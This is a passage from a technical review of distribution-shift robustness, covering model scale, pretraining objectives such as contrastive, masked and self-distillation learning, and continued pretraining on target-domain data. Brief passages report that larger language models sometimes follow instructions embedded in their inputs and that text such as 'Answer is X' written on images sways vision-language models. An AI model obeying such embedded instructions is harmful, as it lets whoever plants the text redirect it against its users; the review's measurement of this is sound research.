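*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) includes a controlled test of model size, though its main subject is a different kind of classifier. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and predicts the class with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. The generative approach beat ERM under all five distribution shifts tested. At Camelyon17's new hospital, for example, it scored 90.8% against 78.3%. However, the generative image model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 it was compared with had 26 million, so size might have explained the result.

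To check, they trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch as ordinary classifiers, each with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. The larger networks did no better on Camelyon17 or on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. On FMoW's satellite images, accuracy rose from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 but did not rise further with ResNet-152.

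ResNet-152 has a little over twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, so this test can't rule out a benefit from a much larger increase. A comparison on text partly addresses this limitation. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, an ordinary classifier scored 35.7% on the worst group, while a generative classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters scored 61.4%.

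Li and colleagues explain why extra capacity helps an ordinary classifier so little. Once the network can classify most of the training birds from the background, the loss on those images is close to zero, so training on them no longer teaches the network anything about the birds. On CivilComments, the training signal from the majority of comments quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed about level in the generative one, which can always improve its model of a comment.

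Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-domain and out-of-domain. But on Camelyon17, one generative model was clearly more accurate at the new hospital than another 5.5 times its size. The team attributes this to overfitting on the limited training set.

### Earlier work on rare groups

In 2020, researchers were concerned that larger networks might be less robust. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the images so that each group, such as waterbirds on land, counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model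 had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit every training image.

An invented example illustrates their explanation. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs show a bird against its usual background. A rule based on the background gets 950 right and leaves 50 to memorize. A rule based on the bird's shape that works 90% of the time leaves 100 to memorize. A large network can memorize the exceptions to either rule, and training tends toward the background rule because it needs less memorizing. A small network cannot memorize the exceptions. The weighting makes the 50 photographs with unusual backgrounds count as much as the other 950, so the background rule would give the small network a weighted error of 50%, compared with 10% for the shape rule.

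The simulations fit this account. Increasing model size did no harm when the groups were the same size or when the misleading feature carried no information. Discarding majority-group images helped a large model more than reweighting did. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the same question with plain ERM, for practitioners who do not know which group each example belongs to. Increasing the depth or width of the networks did not raise worst-group error in any of their main comparisons. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but size made no difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% below that of a ResNet-18.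 Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

These results are compatible with the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that worst-group error under plain ERM was high at every size, so a larger network had little robustness to lose. The flat results for networks trained from scratch also agree with the 2025 ResNet experiments. A plausible reason larger pretrained networks improved is that they retain more useful features from the same pretraining data. It is less clear that they gained effective robustness, because worst-group error can fall when a model improves overall.

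A spurious feature can also be useful in-domain, as the indoor or outdoor setting was for the cat-and-dog classifier. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on such a feature for regression models trained with ERM.

Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments test in-support shifts, not a new domain like Camelyon17's new hospital.

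### Scaling laws for retrieval

The best evidence that size helps in new domains comes from dense retrieval. A dense retriever turns a search query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained BERT language models with 0.5 million to 82 million parameters on MS MARCO, a collection of about half a million English web search queries. They trained each model on the full dataset for 10,000 steps.

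The team tested the retrievers on MS MARCO itself, which gives what they call effectiveness, and without further training on BEIR, a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets. The test measured how well a model picked out the right passage from among 256 random ones. For a model with $|f|$ parameters, the loss followed

$$L(f) = \left(\frac{M}{|f|}\right)^{\mu} + \delta,$$

where $M$ and $\mu$ are fitted constants and $\delta$ is the loss that no increase in size removes. The loss on BEIR fell smoothly as the models grew, but more gradually than the loss on MS MARCO. Chinese models tested on five datasets from other domains showed the same pattern.

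A second fit, covering model size and data size together, gave a model-size exponent of 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.10 for robustness. With plenty of data, doubling the model would remove about 23% of the reducible loss in-domain but only 7% of the reducible loss on the robustness tests. The robustness figure averages BEIR with a test in which attackers replace words in documents to raise the documents' ranking, so it doesn't measure OOD performance alone.

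Liu and colleagues suggest that adding parameters may add vulnerable neurons, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the retrievers' OOD performance rose linearly with their ID performance, but more slowly, at every size. They did not fit a line to check this, so the experiment shows that larger retrievers perform better OOD when the data is held fixed, but not whether they have greater effective robustness.

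They also conclude that robustness depends more on data than effectiveness does. Experiments with 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs support this for BEIR. The joint fit supports it less, because its data exponent is smaller for robustness (0.78) than for effectiveness (1.10).

There is also a theoretical argument that larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that infers a linear rule from $N$ examples in its prompt. Let $\rho$ be how far the test tasks shift from the expected ones, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $m$ the dimension of each attention head. The paper's upper bound on the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus one term proportional to $\rho\sqrt{d/m}$ and another proportional to $\rho^2/\sqrt{N}$. The shift the model can tolerate for a given increase in loss therefore grows at least as fast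 as $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling $m$ doubles the guaranteed tolerance.

In synthetic tests, the tolerable shift grew as $m$ to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters supported this prediction only qualitatively, and models that were poor at learning from examples in the prompt were not robust at any size. The theory concerns shifts in the task, and its upper bound on loss does not show how much better a wide model will do.

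### Altered inputs in language models

Most robustness comparisons between language models of different sizes alter the input but stay in the same domain. They add a typo or an irrelevant document to a question from an existing test and check whether the answer changes. These tests are useful, but they don't measure accuracy in a new domain, because a model trained only on news could ignore every typo and still fail on legal documents.

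Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made 13 kinds of small change to grade-school math problems and tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the changed problems. They scored each model by the percentage of problems on which its answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so lower is better.

| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
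| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Synonyms, idioms and invented words | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Nearly all of the gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each kind of change had only about 100 problems, so the small rise from 70 to 405 billion may be noise. Negation remained the main failure. Adding a "not" can change the correct answer, and the models often failed to account for the changed premise. Otmakhova and colleagues' conclusion that scaling helps only with superficial changes is too strong, since replacing words with synonyms or idioms is more than superficial and the larger models handled it far better than the smallest one did.

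Lee, Jo and colleagues (*Lost in the Noise*, 2026) saw a similar leveling off in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They placed irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages before questions from 11 datasets. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but only the step from 4 to 8 billion parameters brought a large improvement, and the 14- and 32-billion models performed almost the same. In *RARE* (2025), which tests question answering with retrieved documents, the 14-billion model was more robust than both the smaller Qwen3 models and the 32-billion one.

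Retrievers built on language models also tend to become more stable with size. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compares Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On one question-answering dataset, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against the smallest model and 11.0% of the time against the largest. The trend did not hold in every setting.

A larger model can also be worse at ignoring instructions that it should treat as data. When *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on inputs containing such instructions, smaller Qwen3 models sometimes did better than much larger ones. A model that is good at following instructions may also follow ones it should ignore.

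*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) separates two effects of context that change in opposite directions as models grow. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split in 20 models from four families. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the tendency to favor a sentence merely because it appeared in the prompt fell from 3.91 to 3.35 on the paper's scale, while a preceding statement's influence on the response that matched the question rose from 0.06 to 0.27. A single robustness score would not show both trends.

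### Altered images in vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, resized and rotated images, or wrote text on them, and counted how often a model's answer to a multiple-choice question changed. The table gives results, in percent, on SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. The last column is the share of images for which at least one alteration changed the answer.

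| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Answers changed by written text | Images with any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.0 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.0 | 31.6 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9 | 8.7 | 25.5 |

In each family, the larger models were more accurate on unaltered images but no more stable. Stability fell most clearly with size in Gemma-3. The 8B Qwen model was about as stable as the 2B one, so instability did not rise steadily with size. A 32B Qwen model was less stable than either, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 44.1% under this scoring method, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on it.

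A model can also give stable answers because it makes little use of the picture. The smallest LLaVA model changed its answers least, but its accuracy was only 33% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The written text was often an instruction such as "Answer is X". For the 2B Qwen model, such text changed 19.2% of answers while random letters changed 6.4%, so much of the instability came from following the text. This resembles the problem of distracting instructions more than a failure to recognize objects in a new setting.

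### Size and data together

Only two of these experiments changed the domain while holding the training data fixed. In one, ResNets on Camelyon17 and FMoW gained little or nothing from size, and in the other, retrievers on BEIR gained steadily. The ResNets started from random weights and varied about twofold in size, whereas the retrievers started from pretrained weights and varied more than a hundredfold. So increasing size alone probably raises OOD accuracy as long as the data, including the pretraining data, contains something a smaller model failed to learn.

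None of these experiments shows that size alone raises effective robustness. Generative classifiers did gain effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments without extra data, but they were trained with a different objective.

Liu and colleagues used their scaling laws to predict how model size affects performance under fixed budgets of $5,000 and $10,000, with each labeled query-passage pair costing about $0.60. Enlarging the model improves both in-domain and robustness scores at first. Beyond some size, the larger model leaves too little money for data and performance falls, with the robustness score tending to fall first.

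## Supervised, contrastive and masked pretraining compared

Two networks of the same size, pretrained on the same photographs, can learn different features because the pretraining objective determines which information in an image helps lower the loss. Most image models learn by predicting labels, matching an image with another view of itself or with its caption, reconstructing hidden parts of the image, or reproducing the outputs of a slowly changing copy of themselves.

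### What each objective rewards

In supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict labels that people assigned. Two photographs of Labradors have the same label, so training tends to give them nearly the same features and discard the differences between them.

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo need no labels. They make two views of each image by random cropping and color changes, and train the network to tell which views came from the same image. Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, use a loss that for one view amounts to

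$$-\log \frac{e^{u\cdot u^{+}/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot u^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{u^-} e^{u\cdot u^{-}/\tau}}.$$

Here $u$ is the view's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and $u^{+}$ is the vector of the other view of the same image. The sum runs over the vectors $u^{-}$ of all views of other images in the batch, called negatives. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. If a view has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with each of 100 negatives, the fraction is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. If one of the negatives also had a similarity of 0.8, the fraction would drop to 0.45 and the loss would rise to 0.81. Training therefore separates the view most strongly from the most similar other images, even when they show the same kind of object, and this preserves differences within a class. CLIP's loss has the same form, with the caption in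 place of the second view.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into patches, hides most of them (usually 75%), and passes only the visible ones through the backbone. A small decoder then predicts the hidden pixels, and the loss is the squared error of its predictions. This loss never compares images with each other. It rewards learning how the parts of an image fit together, and the resulting features capture less about what the image shows. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, notes that such methods usually need full fine-tuning to compete with methods that learn to tell images apart.

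DINO and its successors use self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network share one architecture, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Each image yields two large crops and several small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops, the student processes all of them, and the loss is

$$\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\ \sum_{x'\neq x} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big),$$

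where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the large crops, $x'$ is any other crop of the same image, $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's outputs as probabilities, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between them. A small crop of a dog's ear thus has to produce the same output as the whole dog. There are no negatives, so a network could solve this task by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents that by subtracting the teacher's average output and sharpening what remains. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a loss on individual patches, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for patches it cannot see.

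### Three objectives on the same photographs

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, fully fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets, producing 1,330 trained models. Three of the seven are vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16), pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, one with labels, one with MoCo and one with MAE. A fourth was pretrained with labels on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet. The table gives scores in percent after training with ERM and ordinary augmentation. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

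| Test | Labels | MoCo | MAE | Labels, 14 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 76.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.5 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 37.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 90.1 | 89.9 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 38.9 | 34.0 | 28.4 | 39.0 |
| DomainNet, hidden domain | 47.7 | 47.5 | 43.6 | 47.4 |

Among the three models pretrained on the same dataset, MAE was best on satellite images and tissue slides and worst on camera-trap photos and DomainNet. This held for all five training algorithms tested, including CORAL and group DRO. On Waterbirds, supervised pretraining was clearly worst under ERM, but the three models scored within a point of one another under group DRO.

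Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the kind of image. Satellite images and tissue slides have no single dominant object, so fine detail matters, and models learn detail by reconstructing patches. Camera-trap photos and DomainNet require naming an object, which models learn to do from ImageNet labels. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

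The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the pretraining objective, but the team used published weights, so the models may have differed in pretraining length and augmentation. The result also depends on the architecture. With a ResNet-50, MoCo beat label pretraining on all five datasets, by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but with the vision transformer it did better on only two.

Pretraining on more labeled data helped as much as a better objective on some datasets and not at all on others. On Waterbirds, FMoW and Camelyon17, the larger ImageNet brought the supervised transformer to within about a point of the best self-supervised score or above it. It gave no improvement on iWildCam and DomainNet, where supervised pretraining had already done best.

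### Distorted images

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares the objectives on distorted images instead of new domains. Its first test applies the distortions only after pretraining. The researchers used 11 frozen ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ordinary ImageNet images, two with labels and nine without. They applied fixed distortions, such as changing the brightness or shuffling the patches of every image in the same order, to five other datasets and classified each image by its nearest neighbors in feature space.

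The label-trained models lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, and the others lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. Differences in general quality do not explain this. DeepCluster, which groups images without labels, has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as one of the label-trained models (75.2% against 75.5%) but lost 36.0% where that model lost 40.7%. (The paper calls all nine methods contrastive, although several use no negatives.)

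Relative losses can mislead when models start from different accuracies. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an MAE transformer lost 29.0% of its accuracy under distortion and a DINO transformer lost 33.7%. But MAE started from 53.7% accuracy and DINO from 83.9%, and DINO remained more accurate under every distortion.

In the second test, the researchers distorted the pretraining images, and the ranking reversed. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy over eight kinds of distortion. The label-trained network lost about 11% (the paper gives 6.65%, but the eight losses it lists average 11%). The likely cause is random cropping. When an image's patches are out of order, a crop no longer shows a coherent part of the scene, so the network learns little from matching two crops. When the researchers cropped CIFAR-10 images before shuffling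 them, MoCo lost about as little accuracy as the label-trained network.

MoCo lost less accuracy than supervised training when the pretraining images looked normal but came from a different distribution. When synthetic copies from an image generator replaced the CIFAR-10 pretraining images, accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 0.5% for MoCo and 8.9% for the supervised network. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, instead of a balanced set of the same size, lowered accuracy by 0.7% for MoCo and 3.2% for the supervised network. The supervised network was still more accurate in that experiment, at 44.9% against MoCo's 32.1%, so MoCo's smaller loss is not a reason to choose it there.

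During supervised training, the features of each class drew closer together, while under MoCo they spread out. Adding a small term to the supervised loss that rewards spread-out features raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled patches from 39.7% to 44.3% and did not change accuracy on normal images. This supports the idea that supervised training discards information that is useful later, though the experiment used only a small network and a small dataset.

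### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

The best objective can also depend on how much of the model changes after pretraining. Mishra and colleagues pretrained two copies of a large transformer, one with SimCLR and one with MAE, on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million varied images. Both models trained on the same images for the same length of time, so the comparison isolates the objective better than one between published weights. With a linear probe on ImageNet, SimCLR scored 73.4% and MAE 64.1%. After full fine-tuning, they scored 85.5% and 85.4%.

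With ImageNet as the pretraining data, the ranking of methods can reverse between linear probing and fine-tuning. In published results for ViT-B models, MoCo reaches 76.7% and MAE 68.0% under linear probing, but after fine-tuning MAE is slightly ahead, at 83.6% to MoCo's 83.0%.

A linear probe can use only the information that a weighted sum of the features reveals. Contrastive training and self-distillation apply their loss to a single vector for the whole image and place similar images close together, so a linear head can separate many classes without changes to the backbone. MAE applies its loss to a decoder's pixel output. Its features may contain much of the same information, but in a form that only additional nonlinear layers can extract. Full fine-tuning adapts the backbone's own layers to extract it. MAE's lead on tissue slides and satellite images came after full fine-tuning, so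 it may not hold with a frozen backbone.

These accuracies are in-domain, but Mishra and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A model trained with both the contrastive and masked objectives, plus a term for predicting added noise, beat SimCLR and MAE in nearly all cases. It also had the best linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after JFT-300M pretraining, 75.4%, which suggests that models learn partly different things from the two objectives.

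### The argument for captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that training on captions makes a model more robust than training on labels, even when the images are the same. They prove this for linear encoders on simplified data.

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A feature $z_{core}$ describes the animal, with mean $+1$ for cows, $-1$ for camels, and variance $\sigma^2$, because individual animals look different. A feature $z_{spu}$ describes the background, close to $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, with little variation. In training, the background matches the animal with a probability $p$ close to 1, while in the target domain it is random. After contrastive training with captions that describe everything in the picture, the similarity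 between an image and the prompt for class $y'$ (again $+1$ or $-1$) is approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y' z_{core} + (2p-1)\,y' z_{spu}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $p$ near 1, the animal has weight 2 and the background weight 1. The model recognizes a cow on grass 93% of the time. It recognizes a cow on sand if $2z_{core}-1>0$, which happens 69% of the time. Its average accuracy in the target domain is 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. A supervised linear classifier in the same setup relies on the steadier background feature, so it gets at most 67% overall and at most 33% on animals against the wrong background.

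The extra weight $\sigma^2$ on the animal comes from the captions. If they describe how each cow looks, image and caption vary together, and the loss rewards the model for telling one cow from another. If every caption just mentions a cow, $\sigma^2$ drops out of the formula, so animal and background have equal weight and the model is right about cows on sand only half the time. Describing the background in more detail makes almost no difference.

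The second mechanism involves features that appear in several classes. If all pictures labeled "tree" show green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Captions of wolf pictures that mention bare trees in the background can correct this. Xue and colleagues prove that, in an example where the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, supervised learning reaches at most 60% accuracy and caption training can reach 100%. The 100% guarantee requires enough classes that share features, about 3,600 under their condition with the values in this example.

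This account is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images and not its captions. The theory can explain part of the finding, because it predicts that uninformative captions won't help, and the titles and tags of Flickr photographs are often uninformative. But captions can't be necessary, because Fang's group reached similar robustness without a text encoder.

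The experiments by Xue and colleagues on real photographs are weak evidence against this. They trained a small three-layer network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, so this experiment did not compare objectives for pretraining a backbone. The caption-trained version had higher effective robustness, but lower in-domain accuracy and only comparable OOD accuracy. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness, as predicted. In a separate test with encoders trained from scratch, removing the contrast between images of the same class also reduced robustness.

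*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappears when a linear classifier is trained on its features with the full ImageNet training set. Xue and colleagues take this as support for their account, arguing that fitting the classifier is supervised learning and brings back its weaknesses. But the training images also affect the features. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that many robust CLIP models have unusual "outlier" features, and that these features distinguish them from non-robust models, including CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

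Training on captions has a clearer advantage in tests with misleading clues, as the theory would predict, but it protects models only partially. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), manipulating the planted clues made a network trained on labels fail completely, while a fine-tuned CLIP-style model still failed almost half the time. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP depends less on spurious correlations than linear classifiers do, but performs much worse when a class name has two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contains written words.

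### DINOv3 and the image-text encoders of 2025

For several years, the best models trained on images alone were less accurate OOD than the best caption-trained ones. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) largely closed that gap. Its 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained without captions or labels, mainly on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion Instagram images. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on ImageNet. The DINOv3 team measured all of these models except ViT-22B, whose scores come from a slightly different procedure.

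| Model | Learned from | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7B | images | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, 1.1B | images | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO, 7B | images | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
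| EVA-CLIP, 18B | captions | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| ViT-22B | labels | 89.5 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 |

DINOv3 is within about two points of Perception Encoder, the best caption-trained model in the table, on every shifted test set. The models differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which objective is better. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, while ViT-22B trained on 3 to 4 billion labeled images.

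On ImageNet-R, accuracy varies more within each kind of model than between the best of each kind, which are about a point apart. Models trained on images alone range from 75.6% to 91.1%, and caption-trained models from 85.2% to 92.2%. Web-DINO has the same number of parameters as DINOv3 and a similar objective, yet it trails by more than 15 points. Its training images were not curated, but that probably explains only part of the gap. In short training runs of DINOv3, replacing raw images with the curated mixture raised ObjectNet accuracy by only 2.5 points.

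Results are similar for models of equal size. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller DINOv3 networks to imitate the large one. At about 300 million parameters, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder scored 88.1%, 89.2% and 87.7% on ImageNet-R, and all three were within 0.2 points of one another on ObjectNet. Among the smaller ViT-B versions, the two models that learned from captions had the highest and lowest ImageNet-R scores, 80.6% for SigLIP 2 and 68.4% for Perception Encoder. DINOv3 scored 76.7%.

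These scores do not show how well DINOv3 handles unseen domains. Instagram presumably contains many drawings and paintings, and Siméoni and colleagues do not report removing them, so DINOv3 probably saw styles like those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch during pretraining. In addition, a tenth of the training batches consisted entirely of ImageNet images, which may have helped the linear probes.

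Older comparisons of label-trained and caption-trained models have similar problems. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that label-trained models beat CLIP on most variants of ImageNet but lost to it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The label-trained models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes, which the test sets share, so this result reflects that fine-tuning as well as the pretraining objective.

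### Tasks that need detail

Models with nearly equal classification accuracy can differ widely on dense tasks, which need a prediction for every part of an image. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen patch features to mark the objects in ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. DINOv3 reached 55.9 and DINOv2 reached 49.5, while SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained to match images with captions, reached 42.7 and 38.9. A caption describes the whole image, so matching it does little to keep each patch's features tied to that patch's content.

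DINOv3's training shows that the two abilities can conflict. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation scores began to fall after about 200,000 steps because distant, unrelated patches had acquired similar features. To counter this, DINOv3 uses Gram anchoring, which penalizes differences between the similarities of all pairs of patches in an image and those from an earlier version of the model. This raised the ADE20k segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 points.

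Web-DINO scored only 42.7 on ADE20k, the same as SigLIP 2, so self-distillation does not guarantee good patch features.

DINOv3 also had an advantage in a new domain. COCO-O contains the same object classes as COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, under six kinds of shift. A detector built on the frozen DINOv3 backbone scored 66.4 on COCO-O, while the best earlier system, a fully fine-tuned variant of Perception Encoder, scored 64.0. On COCO itself they were almost level, at 65.6 and 65.3 respectively. Besides pretraining, the two systems differ in backbone size, detector design and whether the backbone was frozen, so the gain cannot be credited to self-distillation alone.

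## Continued pretraining on unlabeled data from the target domain

CLIP's accuracy on drawings falls by more than half when its pretraining data contains almost no drawings. A team whose target domain is missing from a model's pretraining data can rarely afford to pretrain a new model, but it can use continued pretraining. This means training the existing model further on unlabeled text or images from the target domain, with a contrastive, masked or other self-supervised objective. The team then fine-tunes the model on labeled data.

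It matters a great deal whether those labels come from the target domain. If they do, the model is fine-tuned on the same kind of input it will be used on. If they come only from source domains, the task is domain adaptation, and the model must apply what it learned to inputs that look different. Good results with target labels do not show that it can do this.

### Language models fine-tuned on target labels

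Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) popularized the procedure for language models in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started from RoBERTa, which had learned by predicting hidden words in 160 GB of English books, news, encyclopedia articles and web pages. They continued that training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews, with 2 to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each domain. Then they fine-tuned each model on two classification tasks from its domain. As a control, they fine-tuned models on the same tasks after continued pretraining on an unrelated domain, such as reviews for the biomedical tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

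| Domain and task | Labeled examples | RoBERTa | Continued on the same domain | Continued on an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemical–protein relations | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts | 18,040 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purpose of citations | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
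| News: partisan articles | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News: topics | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: film sentiment | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on an unrelated domain usually hurt performance, so the gains do not come from more training alone. The two kinds of scientific paper share fewer common words with RoBERTa's original training text than news and reviews do. Computer science gained the most. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining helps more when the target domain is further from the original data.

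The number of labels could also explain why some tasks gained more than others. Both computer science tasks had few labeled examples, while both review tasks had many. Cutting the sentence-role task to 500 labels raised its gain from continued pretraining from 0.4 to 3.2 points, although the domain was the same. The 12-point gain on citations is also unreliable, because that test set has only 139 examples and the gain on the development set was 1.9 points. Domain distance probably matters, but these eight tasks cannot show how much.

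One variant continues pretraining only on the task's own training texts, without their labels. It ran nearly 60 times faster than pretraining on the full domain corpus and gave better results on five of the eight tasks. But the benefit is narrow. A model that had continued pretraining on texts from the sentence-role task scored 80.4 on chemical–protein relations, below plain RoBERTa's 81.9.

### WILDS 2.0 and labels from the source domains only

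*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, creating WILDS 2.0, and compared ERM with several ways of using them. CORAL and DANN match features between the labeled and unlabeled data. Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student train on the model's own predictions for the unlabeled examples. The self-supervised methods pretrain with SwAV (a contrastive method that compares cluster assignments) for images and masked-word prediction for text, then fine-tune on source labels.

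The table gives out-of-domain scores. Where a column names two methods, it shows the better score.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL or DANN | Pseudo-Label or FixMatch | Noisy Student | Self-supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
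| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | 50.5 | – | 42.7 | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments, worst group | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile user | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | 53.9 |

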